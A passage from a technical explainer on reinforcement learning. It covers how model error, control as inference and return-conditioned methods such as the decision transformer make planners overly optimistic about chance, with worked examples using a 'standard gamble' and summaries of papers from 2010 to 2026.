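He then changed only how the planner used the model. The model's predictions came with a probability distribution, which was wide where there was little data. The new planner averaged over that distribution instead of treating the central prediction as certain. Dropping the pole cost 1,000,000, so even a 1% chance of dropping it added 10,000 to a plan's expected cost. On its first attempt, the new policy moved the cart to the target from 17 units away, at a cost of 12,393. It was extremely careful, keeping the pole within 0.13 radians of vertical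 and overshooting the target rather than braking hard. Each run provided more data, and by the third the cost had fallen to 6,270 and the policy still had not dropped the pole.

The second planner minimized the plain average cost. It looks risk-averse because it took the model's uncertainty into account in a task where failure was heavily penalized.

Schneider pointed out that his own method wrongly assumed the model's errors at successive steps were independent. An error at one step usually means a similar error at the next. Independent errors partly cancel, so the assumption makes long plans look more certain than they are. If the error at each of ten steps has a standard deviation of 1, the total error has a standard deviation of about 3.2 if the errors are independent and 10 if they are all the same.

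In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) called "model bias" one of the key problems of learning with a model. They used a probabilistic model and carried its uncertainty through the whole plan, which let their system learn control tasks from scratch in only a few trials. According to course slides from the University of Toronto (2016), PILCO has the same flaw as Schneider's method, which is that it treats uncertainty about the model as noise that is uncorrelated over time.

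In 2018, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues reported the problem in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks represent both the model and the policy. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (ME-TRPO), they found that the policy tended to exploit regions where the model had too little data, which made training unstable. They trained the policy on an ensemble of models so that an error in one network was less likely to mislead it.

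### How large the gap is in recent systems

The direct way to measure the curse is to compare the return an agent predicts for its chosen plan with the return it gets. Two papers from 2026 made this comparison for planners that use gradients, which means they calculate how a small change in each action would affect the predicted return and adjust the actions accordingly. This kind of search might be especially prone to finding plans that the model overrates.

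*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tests a planner that takes five action sequences proposed by a learned policy, improves each with one gradient step, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then plans again. To check whether the policy was exploiting the model, Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, a task in which the agent has to swing up a chaotic two-link pendulum. They used the version built on Dreamer, a system that trains its policy on sequences simulated by a learned model. The average difference between predicted and actual returns was quite small over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and they concluded that the policy might not be exploiting the model.

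Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, found a much larger gap. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching any hazards, using a model trained on a fixed set of recorded data. Younger compared a gradient-based planner with two that sample tens of thousands of action sequences and keep refining the best ones, and with a hybrid that starts the gradient-based search from a sampled plan.

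All the planners were too optimistic, by 2.05 to 2.19 when they planned 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. These errors are large, given that the hybrid planner earned a total reward of about 2.3 per episode at the longer horizons. But the hybrid was hardly more optimistic than the samplers, and the difference of 0.02 to 0.05 at 30 steps could easily be due to chance. The purely gradient-based planner was the most optimistic at 20 and 30 steps but the least optimistic at 10.

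Younger found no evidence that the hybrid exploits the model more than sampling does. The hybrid may still exploit the model, since the samplers also choose the plans with the highest predictions. A better baseline would be the prediction error for plans picked at random. In the example with ten equal actions, that error averages 0, compared with 1.54 for the chosen action, so all of the gap comes from selection. If random plans in Younger's task were also overrated by about 2, selection would explain almost none of his gap.

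The measurement also leaves out many failures. It includes only steps that come at least 299 steps before the end of an episode, and an episode ends as soon as the robot touches a hazard. When the planners kept a safety margin, about two-thirds of these accidents happened in the first 300 steps, so most episodes that ended in an accident contributed little or nothing to the average.

The planners were much less likely to overrate safety. With a horizon of 10 steps and a safety margin, 93–98% of accidents followed a plan that the model had rated as unsafe. When the model rated its plan as safe, the hybrid planner had an accident within 10 steps only about once in 2,500 steps. In the main comparison, between a fifth and a quarter of its episodes still ended in an accident, usually because it had failed to find a plan that the model rated as safe.

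Trusting a model's predictions can do far more damage than this, as it did to the language-model agents that Zhu and colleagues tested.

### Short horizons, replanning and value estimates

Spieler and Behnke suggest two reasons for their small gap. The planner looked only 15 steps ahead, which limited how far errors could build up. It also replanned after every action, so the agent never acted on the model's predictions for later steps without checking them.

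Replanning doesn't help when the first action is the mistake. In the standard gamble, an agent with p̂ = 0.9 will choose the risky action every time it plans, unless it also updates its model. Schneider's first planner still dropped the pole, even though its policy chose each action based on the actual state of the cart and pole. The model's error may have become visible too late for the policy to recover.

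Their planner also searches very little. It evaluates the model 75 times per decision, compared with 120,000 for PlaNet, an earlier planner that samples action sequences. It considers only five candidate plans, which start close to what the policy would do anyway, so it has fewer chances to find one that the model badly overrates. The full method penalizes uncertain plans, but the Acrobot test didn't use that penalty, so it can't explain the small gap. However, the result is for a single task, and Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that their models may be less accurate elsewhere.

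Younger's explanation concerns the value function instead. A planner that looks 10 steps ahead adds an estimate of what the rest of the task is worth to the predicted rewards. He fitted this estimate to an *upper expectile* of the action values in the data. An expectile is a kind of average that penalizes errors in one direction more than the other. His setting of 0.7 penalizes an estimate that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount, so the result leans towards the values of the better actions.

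For example, suppose the data contains the safe and risky actions of the standard gamble equally often. Their values are −2 and −8, so the ordinary average is −5. The 0.7 expectile is −3.8, because 0.7 × (−2 + 3.8) equals 0.3 × (−3.8 + 8). Younger wanted the planner to do better than whatever had produced the data, without guessing the value of untried actions. But if the robot can't keep choosing actions as good as the estimate implies, its return will be lower than predicted.

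All the planners used the same value function, so this would explain why their gaps were so similar. It doesn't easily explain why the gap grew with the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final value estimate has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.74 after 30. If that estimate were the only source of optimism and equally wrong at both horizons, the gap would have shrunk by about 18%. Errors in the predicted rewards and states may have widened the gap, but Younger trained a separate model for each horizon, so the models could also differ in other ways.

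Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, also focus on the value estimate at the end of a plan. An unreliable estimate can change which plan ranks highest and therefore what data the agent collects next, which then trains the value function. They cite earlier work in which longer lookahead brought diminishing gains even with perfect dynamics, which suggests that errors in the dynamics model aren't the only limit on these systems. A planner with perfect dynamics can still be subject to the optimizer's curse if it has to estimate values.

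### Errors that the gap doesn't show

Value estimates can also be too low. Spieler and Behnke measured the errors in the value estimates of TD-MPC2, a system that plans by sampling, on Dog Run, a task with 38 separate controls. Earlier work had found that TD-MPC2 overestimates values on complex tasks. They saw the same overestimation early in training, but by the end TD-MPC2 was underestimating values.

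A version of TD-MPC2 trained without its planner gave nearly the same low value to every episode from a much better policy, probably because its training data contained no actions that led to high returns. An agent that undervalues good actions in this way may never try them, and comparing its predictions with results won't reveal the problem, because the comparison covers only the plans that the agent chose.

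Acting on the model's predictions corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. In the version of the standard gamble with ten risky actions, an agent that tries each one once will see two of them succeed on average. If it keeps updating its estimates, it will go on choosing a lucky action until that action fails, which takes 1.25 more plays on average, and then almost always abandon it. Over these extra plays, it will lose about 15 in total compared with playing safe. If the agent can't update its model, as when it learns from a fixed dataset, it will keep choosing a lucky action and lose an average of 6 on every play. But suppose one of the ten actions succeeds 95% of the time and fails on its first try. The agent will value it at −10 and never choose it again, even though it is worth −0.5 and is the best action available.

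## When a planner treats chance as under its control

The planners in the last section chose badly because their estimates were wrong. Control as inference can make an agent gamble even when its estimates are correct. In the first half of this section, the agent's model is exact (p̂ = p), so model error cannot explain the gambling.

### Planning by assuming success

In control as inference, a planner works out which actions are probable given a good outcome, so it can use the many tools statisticians have developed for computing conditional probabilities.

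Levine starts from a probability model in which the dynamics p(s'|s,a) connect states and actions. That model describes what can happen, but it contains nothing about what is desirable. To bring in the reward, Levine adds a yes-or-no variable O at each time step, the *optimality variable*, and sets

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s,a))

The variable is a mathematical device that need not correspond to anything in the environment. The higher the reward, the more likely the step is to count as a success. A step with a reward of 0 always counts as a success, while a step with a reward of −2 does so with probability 0.135 and one with a reward of −10 with probability 0.000045. This requires every reward to be zero or negative, because a probability can't exceed 1. If some rewards are positive, the designer can subtract the largest possible reward from all of them, which doesn't change how policies compare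 as long as every episode has the same length.

The planner then assumes that every step was a success. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a sequence of states and actions becomes proportional to

(its probability under the dynamics) × exp(sum of its rewards)

In a deterministic environment, the first factor is the same for every sequence that can happen, so the most probable sequence is the one with the highest return, and finding it is ordinary planning. When chance plays a part, a sequence can also become more probable because the agent was lucky in it, and the formula doesn't distinguish luck from good choices.

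### Working backward from success

To turn this into a policy, the planner computes the probability of success from each point onward. It works from the last step to the first, so Levine calls these probabilities *backward messages*. The message β(s,a) is the probability that all the remaining steps count as successes if the agent takes action a in state s. The message β(s) is the same probability before the agent chooses an action, when all actions are equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to β(s,a).

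The logarithms of these messages behave like values. With Q(s,a) = log β(s,a) and V(s) = log β(s), and leaving out a constant that depends only on the number of actions, the calculation becomes

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E_p[exp V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over the actions

The second line is a soft maximum, which is close to the highest Q when one action's Q is much higher than the others. The first line resembles Bellman's equation without discounting, except that it takes the exponential of the next state's value before averaging and the logarithm afterwards.

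If an action can lead to only one next state, there is nothing to average, so the logarithm and the exponential cancel, leaving the ordinary backup, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'). Levine shows that in this case exact inference maximizes the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. Researchers call this objective maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

If an action can lead to several next states, log E_p[exp V] is never lower than the average of V, and the two are equal only when all the possible next states have the same value. So the error is always optimistic. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) derives the same backup and also describes it as optimistic about the dynamics and risk-seeking.

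### The standard gamble under exact inference

To apply the backup to the standard gamble, we can treat winning and losing as two next states with values of 0 and −10. The messages are then

β(safe) = exp(−2) ≈ 0.135

β(risky) = 0.2 × exp(0) + 0.8 × exp(−10) ≈ 0.200

The safe action's score is log 0.135, or about −2, and the risky action's is log 0.200, or about −1.61. The agent takes the risky action with probability 0.200/(0.200 + 0.135), or about 0.60, and its average return is −5.6. It would get −2 if it always took the safe action.

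The score of −1.61 is the gamble's entropic value at η = 1, so exact inference is one point on a scale of risk attitudes. That point follows from defining the probability of success as exp(reward), not from a deliberate choice by the designer.

The randomness that this method builds into every policy accounts for very little of the gambling. If the risky action paid exactly −8 every time, it would score −8, and the agent would choose it only 0.25% of the time. A designer can make the policy less random by multiplying all the rewards by a constant greater than one. In a deterministic environment, this brings the agent closer to always choosing the best action. But in the standard gamble, multiplying the rewards by ten lowers the safe action's score to −20 and leaves the risky action's at −1.61, so the agent gambles practically every time.

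The size of the possible loss barely affects the risky action's score. If the loss were 1,000,000 instead of 10, the action's average return would be −800,000, but its score would only fall from −1.6093 to −1.6094. The exponential of −10 is already so close to zero that a larger loss can hardly lower the score.

The backup can also make very unlikely successes look attractive over several steps. Suppose the agent gets a return of 0 if it wins three times in a row and −10 if it fails at any point. If it wins each time with probability 0.2, its chance of winning all three is 0.8%.

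| Wins still needed | Average return | Score under exact inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | −1.61 |
| 2 | −9.6 | −3.22 |
| 3 | −9.92 | −4.82 |

An agent that ranks actions by these scores would rather attempt the three wins than accept a certain −5.

Under the posterior dynamics, the probability of winning after the risky action becomes

0.2 × exp(0) / [0.2 × exp(0) + 0.8 × exp(−10)] ≈ 0.9998

As with the lottery in the first section, this is correct about past tries, but the next try still has only a one-in-five chance of winning. Levine points out that conditioning has the same effect on the starting state, so the agent also plans as if it were likely to start somewhere favorable.

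### Buying luck at a price

Levine describes the exact method as assuming that the agent can control the dynamics as well as its own actions, with a penalty for departing from the true dynamics. An identity states the penalty precisely:

log E_p[exp V] = max over q of { E_q[V] − KL(q‖p) }

The left side is the term in the backup. On the right, the agent can replace the real probabilities p with any planning dynamics q, and it receives the average value under q minus the KL divergence of q from p.

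To derive the identity, write Z for E_p[exp V] and define q*(s') = p(s') × exp V(s') / Z, which are the posterior dynamics. For any q, the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q‖q*) = KL(q‖p) − E_q[V] + log Z

Rearranging,

log Z = E_q[V] − KL(q‖p) + KL(q‖q*)

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when q = q*. So E_q[V] − KL(q‖p) cannot exceed log Z, and it reaches log Z when q equals the posterior dynamics.

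In other words, the agent acts as if it could buy better luck, paying one unit of reward for each unit of KL divergence. In the standard gamble, its options look like this:

| Success probability the agent buys | Average return at that probability | Price | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (no change) | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 0.22 | −5.22 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 1.15 | −2.15 |
| 0.99 | −0.1 | 1.54 | −1.64 |
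| 0.9998 | −0.002 | 1.607 | −1.609 |

The score is highest at q = 0.9998. The agent in the first section that planned with q = 0.9 valued the gamble at −1 because it had no penalty for assuming better odds. With the penalty used here, q = 0.9 would lower the score to −2.15, and the safe action would look better.

The penalty for assuming good luck is small because it depends on the logarithm of the probability. Making an event certain carries a penalty of log(1/p), which is 1.6 for an event with probability 0.2, 4.6 for one chance in a hundred, and 13.8 for one in a million. The penalty for ruling out a rare disaster is even smaller. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01, so that it averages −10. Removing the disaster carries a penalty of log(1/0.99), or about 0.01. The action therefore scores −0.01, and the agent chooses it over a certain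 reward of −2 about 88% of the time. Levine likewise notes that an agent with even a little influence over the dynamics would use it to remove unlikely but extremely bad outcomes.

This penalty exists only in the planning objective, and lucky outcomes are no more likely when the agent acts. Levine corrects this by holding the transition probabilities in q equal to those in p and optimizing only the policy.

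Recent work still has to guard against this problem. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) calls it "optimistic inference" and traces it to conditioning on the goal, which favors sequences where chance happens to bring the goal about. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), it also affects a common approximate method that doesn't hold the dynamics fixed, so the inferred dynamics tilt towards high-value next states. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) shows that the problem comes from the optimality variable, not from inference itself. In a single choice with random rewards, inferring a distribution over whole policies gives the same answer as reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, while inference with an optimality variable gives a different one.

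### When the optimistic score is the right one

In some tasks, log E_p[exp V] is the right objective. Fu and colleagues replace the optimality variable with a real event, such as a robot completing its task, and define the reward as the logarithm of the event's probability, so the message β(s,a) is the real probability that the event happens.

Suppose an agent in the standard gamble cares only about surviving, and a reward of r gives it a probability exp(r) of survival. It would survive 13.5% of the time with the safe action and 20% of the time with the risky one, so it should gamble. This calculation uses the real success probability of 0.2 and assumes the agent has no influence over chance. Choosing by the same calculation is a mistake when the rewards are amounts that the designer wants to maximize on average, as they are in most reinforcement learning.

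Fu and colleagues also consider events that need to happen only once, at any time before the end. The backup then becomes

Q(s,a) = log { p(e = 1|s,a) + p(e = 0|s,a) × E_p[exp V(s')] }

where e = 1 means that the event happens at this step. This adds the probability of success now to the probability of success later. For both kinds of task they also give a second derivation that handles chance properly, and recommend it for environments that aren't deterministic.

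### Imitating the episodes that went well

The same mistake can occur in agents that have no dynamics model and never plan. In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. One simple approach, called *return-conditioned supervised learning*, trains a network to predict the recorded agent's action from the state and the return that followed. To get actions from the trained network, the designer gives it a high return as input, and it outputs the actions that usually preceded such a return.

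The best-known example is the decision transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. It uses the same kind of network as a language model and reads an episode as a sequence of states, actions and *returns-to-go* (the total reward from each step to the end). As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the designer sets a target return, and the network predicts an action from the target and the history so far. After the agent takes the action, it lowers the target by the reward it received, adds the new state to the history, and predicts again.

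Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a network learns from unlimited data. By Bayes' rule, its policy is

π(a|s,g) = b(a|s) × P(g|s,a) / P(g|s)

where g is the target return and b is the *behavior policy*, the one that produced the data. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula. The network imitates the behavior policy but gives more weight to actions that were more likely to lead to the target. It doesn't matter whether they led there through skill or luck.

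*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of method with control as inference. Both apply Bayes' rule to success. Control as inference gives every sequence a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, while success conditioning keeps only the sequences that succeeded.

Suppose the recorded agent chose the safe and risky actions of the standard gamble equally often. If the designer asks for a return of 0, the best in the data, the network will always choose the risky action, because every episode with that return came from a winning gamble. In effect, q is 1 among those episodes. If the designer asks for −2, the network will always choose the safe action. Asking for −2 therefore gives a higher average return (−2) than asking for 0 (−8).

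According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), designers generally set the initial target above the theoretical maximum return to encourage the network to produce better episodes, though a target that is much too high hurts performance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a very high target can take the network outside its training data. In the standard gamble, the training examples closest to a target above 0 would be the winning gambles.

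When a task has several steps, even a modest target can make an agent gamble. Suppose the agent plays the gamble twice and its target is a total of −2. In the data, it can get this total only by playing safe once and winning once. If it plays safe first, its remaining target is 0, so it gambles. If it gambles first and loses, its remaining target is +8, which never occurs in the data. Either way it gambles at least once, so its total averages −10 at best, compared with −4 for playing safe twice.

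Imitating only the best episodes is a simpler method with the same fault. In data from the standard gamble, the best 10% of episodes are all winning gambles, so an agent that imitates them will always gamble. The best 60% also include all the safe episodes, and an agent that imitates that 60% will gamble one time in six, for an average return of −3.

### Experiments with lucky data

Several groups studied this problem in 2022. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, pointed out that most offline reinforcement learning benchmarks had hidden it, because their simulated robots and Atari games are deterministic or nearly so. In such environments, a sequence of actions that succeeded once will usually succeed again.

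They built three tasks with more chance in them. The first has three actions, one of which always gives a return of 1. The second returns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. The third also loses on average. The recorded agent chose at random, so two-thirds of the episodes with a return of 1 came from the first action and one-third from the second. With a target of 1, a perfectly trained network would therefore average −2.5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, or about −0.17.

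In the second task, the agent plays Connect Four against an opponent that fails to play in the rightmost column 20% of the time. One of the policies that produced the data always played in that column, so it won some games only because the opponent failed to block. The third task is a version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile.

Paster and colleagues compared a decision transformer, their own method ESPER, and *conservative Q-learning*, which estimates the average return of each action and deliberately errs on the low side. The best possible average score on each task is 1.

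| Task | Decision transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The decision transformer's Connect Four result is uncertain because the paper's table gives 0.8 but its text says the agent couldn't get above 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of its games. Both figures are below ESPER's, but only the lower one is also below conservative Q-learning's.

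The gambling and 2048 results are clearer. The decision transformer did no better on 2048 when trained on all 5 million steps than on 5% of them. The formula predicts this, because more episodes only make the network better at estimating the wrong probabilities. Each result comes from three training runs. The tasks were designed to expose this weakness, so the results don't show how often it matters in practice.

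In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with a choice between a 1% chance of 100 and a sure 10. An agent whose target is 100 picks the 1% chance, which is worth 1 on average. They also tested a case, previously analyzed by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, in which no target makes the agent choose well. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the agent that generated the data chose the better action only 10% of the time. Successes from the two actions are therefore equally common in the data, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. With a target of 1, a network trained on this data chooses each action half the time and averages 0.5, whereas always choosing the better action would average 0.9. The only other return in the data is 0, and a target of 0 makes the network's choices worse.

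In this last case, the network's error comes from combining how often an action succeeds with how often the recorded agent tried it, rather than from a rare large payoff. A bad action can therefore look good because the agent tried it often. Imitating only the successful episodes gave the same even split. Levine's form of control as inference avoids this particular error because it treats all actions as equally likely beforehand.

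### Conditioning on what the agent controls

Paster and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both proposed changing what the network conditions on. Paster and colleagues prove that if a target occurs in the data, a perfectly trained agent can reach it reliably only if knowing that an episode reached the target doesn't change the probabilities of that episode's state transitions. In the terms used here, conditioning on the target must leave q equal to p. This holds for the agent's action but not for a return of 0 in the standard gamble, because knowing that return raises the probability of winning from 0.2 to 1.

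ESPER uses a neural network to sort the recorded episodes into groups. A second network predicts the next state with the help of the group label, while the first is trained to make the label useless for this prediction but still informative about the agent's actions. ESPER then replaces each episode's return with its group's average and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy. In the standard gamble, it would ideally put all the risky episodes in one group, with an average of −8, and all the safe ones in another, with an average of −2. The designer could then ask for the higher average, −2, and the agent would choose the safe option.

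Paster and colleagues note that the method needs a reasonably good model of the dynamics and that training two networks against each other can be unstable. Yang and colleagues add that it doesn't account for randomness in the rewards and can fail to distinguish two very different behaviors with the same average return.

One alternative conditions the policy on a learned code that summarizes the future of an episode. Training constrains the code to contain no information about rewards or next states beyond what the history and the current action already provide. To act, the agent samples many codes, estimates the average return for each, and conditions its policy on the code with the highest estimate. If training satisfies the constraint perfectly and the data match the environment, the estimate for each code equals the average return the agent will get by using it.

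In the two-action task above, this method came close to the best possible score with 1,000 samples. Yang and colleagues also tested it on FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid and sometimes slips sideways. The method performed about as well as a decision transformer when 30% of the actions in the data were random, and better when 50% were. At 70%, it still learned reasonable policies, while the decision transformer was barely better than plain imitation. In simulated robots with noise added to their movements, the method's advantage was greatest on the harder tasks, such as controlling a humanoid.

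Some more recent work addresses a different weakness: return-conditioned agents can't combine the good parts of different episodes. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) set the target at every step to the highest return-to-go recorded from the current state. This performed better than a decision transformer on several simulated control tasks, but it could make the problem with luck worse. In the standard gamble, the highest return-to-go in the data is 0, so a policy that follows this rule exactly would always gamble. Liu and colleagues begin their analysis with deterministic environments, where the rule is safe because the agent can get the highest recorded return again.

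The argument also applies to planners that generate entire sequences of states and actions, for example with a diffusion model. If such a planner conditions on a high return, the next states it generates come from the posterior dynamics, so its plans will depend on good luck.

### When conditioning is harmless

Conditioning on success causes no optimism about chance when the dynamics are deterministic. The starting state can still be random, as long as the agent sees it before choosing. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned policy is then optimal if its target is the best achievable return from the starting state and that return occurs in the data. Meeting the second condition can take a lot of data. In one of their deterministic examples with H steps, the agent needs on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded episodes to learn to prefer the better first action, which is on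 the order of 10 billion episodes for 20 steps.

A planner that treats chance as under its control may do badly even in an almost deterministic environment. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, another gives 1 with 1% probability and 0 otherwise, and both appear equally often in the data. An agent with a target reward of 1 always takes the second action and averages 0.01.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a general limit on how far the agent can fall short of its target. It assumes that the agent updates the target by subtracting each reward, as a decision transformer does:

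target − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is the largest probability that a step departs from its usual outcome, and α is the smallest probability, over the possible starting states, that a recorded episode reaches the target. In the example above, ε is 0.01 and α is 0.005, so the limit is about 2, which is useless because the agent can't fall short by more than 1. With ε = 0.0001, α = 0.1 and ten steps, the limit is 0.12 out of a possible return of 10. The guarantee is useful only if unusual outcomes are much rarer than episodes that reach the target. A more ambitious target usually makes α smaller and the guarantee weaker.

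Chance can also be harmless in control as inference if it affects every action equally. Suppose a coin toss lowers the agent's return by 3 half the time, whichever action it chooses. This lowers each action's average return by 1.5 but its score by only 0.64, so the agent is too optimistic about the coin. But because every action's score falls by the same amount, the coin doesn't affect what the agent does.

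## Keeping the dynamics fixed, and what that still assumes

Levine corrects the optimism of exact inference by holding the transition probabilities fixed, so that conditioning on success changes only the agent's choices. The planner looks for the policy whose trajectories, under the real transition probabilities, come closest to the success-conditioned distribution. This is *structured variational inference*, which approximates a complicated distribution with the best member of a simpler family. The designer chooses the family, and so decides what the approximation can vary.

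### Deriving the corrected objective

Let τ stand for a whole sequence of states and actions, and let O mean that every step counted as a success. The planner approximates p(τ|O) with a distribution of the form

q(τ) = p(s₁) × Π p(s'|s,a) × Π π(a|s)

where s₁ is the starting state and Π means a product over the steps. Only the policy π is free. For any q, Bayes' rule gives

log p(O) = E_q[log p(τ,O) − log q(τ)] + KL(q(τ)‖p(τ|O))

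The KL divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right can't exceed log p(O). Statisticians call p(O) the evidence, and this term the *evidence lower bound*. Since log p(O) doesn't depend on q, any change to the policy that raises the bound lowers the KL divergence between q and p(τ|O) by the same amount.

Apart from a constant that depends on the number of actions, the two logarithms inside the bound are

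log p(τ,O) = log p(s₁) + Σ log p(s'|s,a) + Σ r(s,a)

log q(τ) = log p(s₁) + Σ log p(s'|s,a) + Σ log π(a|s)

The starting-state and transition terms are the same in both lines, so they cancel when we subtract:

bound = E_q[Σ r(s,a) − Σ log π(a|s)]

This is the expected return plus the entropy of the policy. Exact inference maximizes the same objective, but only when the environment is deterministic.

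To find the best policy, Levine works backward from the last step. There, the bound is highest when the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(reward). The same argument applies at every earlier step, with the action's score in place of its reward:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E_p[V(s')]

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summed over the actions

Exact inference had log E_p[exp V(s')] in the first line, where this backup has the ordinary average of V(s').

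### The standard gamble with fixed dynamics

The risky action now scores −8 instead of −1.61, while the safe action still scores −2. The agent takes the risk with probability exp(−8)/(exp(−8) + exp(−2)), or about 0.0025, down from 0.60. Four policies show what the new objective rewards:

| Probability of the risky action | Average return | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.0025 (best) | −2.01 | 0.02 | −1.998 |
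| 0.5 | −5 | 0.69 | −4.31 |
| 0.60 (exact inference) | −5.58 | 0.67 | −4.90 |

The remaining 0.25% comes from the entropy term. A designer can reduce it by lowering the *temperature* α, which multiplies the entropy. As α approaches 0, the policy approaches the one with the highest average return. Setting α to 0.1 has the same effect as multiplying the rewards by ten, which now makes the agent play safe almost every time instead of gambling. The size of the loss also matters again, because the score is now the average return.

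The best total in the table is −1.998, while exact inference gives −1.09 for log p(O) with the same constant left out. The difference, 0.91, is the best policy's remaining KL divergence from the success-conditioned distribution. The planner could close this gap only by changing the gamble's odds, because the gamble wins 99.98% of the time in the success-conditioned distribution. Closing it would therefore not be an improvement, although a smaller gap is better in most uses of variational inference.

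In *Variational Inference for Model-Free and Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Leibfried (2022) derives a more general version that replaces the entropy term with a penalty for departing from a prior policy. Even if the prior policy takes the risk 90% of the time, the corrected policy takes it only about 2% of the time.

The entropy term still causes one distortion in longer tasks. V(s) includes the entropy of future choices, so a state with two actions worth −2 each has a value of −2 + log 2, or about −1.31. The agent therefore prefers that state to a guaranteed −1.5. This preference for having options appears even when the dynamics are deterministic, and it weakens as the temperature falls.

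### Causal entropy

Ziebart reached the same kind of policy in 2010 from a different problem, *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. Usually many reward functions fit the behavior equally well. Ziebart's earlier method, from 2008, handled this by choosing the distribution over paths with the highest entropy among those that match the expert's statistics. According to *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024), that method was meant for deterministic environments. With random transitions, there may be no policy that produces this distribution under the real dynamics.

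The reason is that the entropy of a whole path has two sources. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates them:

entropy of the path = entropy of the state transitions + causal entropy of the actions

The *causal entropy* adds up the randomness of each action given the state in which the agent chose it. "Causal" means that an action can depend on past states but not future ones (*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, 2026). Ziebart's 2010 method maximizes only this part of the entropy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the part that comes from the environment a "bonus entropy" that can attract a policy to places where the environment is very random.

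Suppose an agent can choose between a certain reward of −5 and a coin toss that gives 0 or −10. Both average −5, but the coin toss has an entropy of log 2, so an agent that maximizes average reward plus the entropy of the whole path picks it two-thirds of the time. With causal entropy instead, the agent picks each option half the time. An agent using exact inference would pick the coin toss about 99% of the time, because of the chance of getting 0 rather than the randomness itself.

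The two approaches agree because the transition entropy disappears with the other transition terms in the inference derivation. Deterministic dynamics have no transition entropy to remove, and *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that Ziebart's two methods are then identical.

### When the fixed dynamics are the wrong ones

The derivation used the real transition probabilities p twice, once in the distribution that the planner approximates and once in the approximation. A planner with a learned model doesn't have p, so it puts p̂ in both places. The terms still cancel and the algebra looks the same, but the average is now over sequences that the model predicts:

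bound = E_p̂[Σ r(s,a) − Σ log π(a|s)]

The correction has removed the agent's optimism relative to p̂. Any optimism in p̂ itself is still there.

Suppose the model gives the risky action a success probability of 0.9. The corrected planner values the risky action at −1 and takes it with probability exp(−1)/(exp(−1) + exp(−2)), or about 0.73. It gets −6.39 on average, which is worse than the −5.58 that exact inference gets with an accurate model.

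| Success probability in the model | Risk taken, exact inference | Risk taken, fixed dynamics | Real average return, fixed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (accurate) | 60% | 0.25% | −2.01 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 5% | −2.28 |
| 0.8 | 86% | 50% | −5 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 73% | −6.39 |
| 1 | 88% | 88% | −7.28 |

In the bottom row, the correction makes no difference. The chance of success in the model is 1, as it might be after one lucky try, so the model contains no randomness for the planner to be optimistic about. The same is true of any model that predicts a single next state for each action, however random the environment is. Lowering the temperature doesn't help either. With a temperature of 0.1 and a modelled chance of success of 0.9, the agent gambles more than 99.99% of the time.

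Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Control as Hybrid Inference*, show how this substitution happens in practice. They define the environment's dynamics separately from the dynamics model, whose parameters the agent may learn. They then set the transitions in the approximation equal to the model's, so the terms that cancel are the model's rather than the environment's. In their implementation, the model is an ensemble of five neural networks fitted to the agent's data. A policy network proposes a sequence of actions, and a planner improves it using the model.

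This worked better than either the policy network or the planner alone on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. But the planner looked only seven steps ahead, which limits how far model errors can build up, and simulated robots like this one usually involve little randomness. So the result gives little evidence about how well the method would work when the model's probabilities are wrong.

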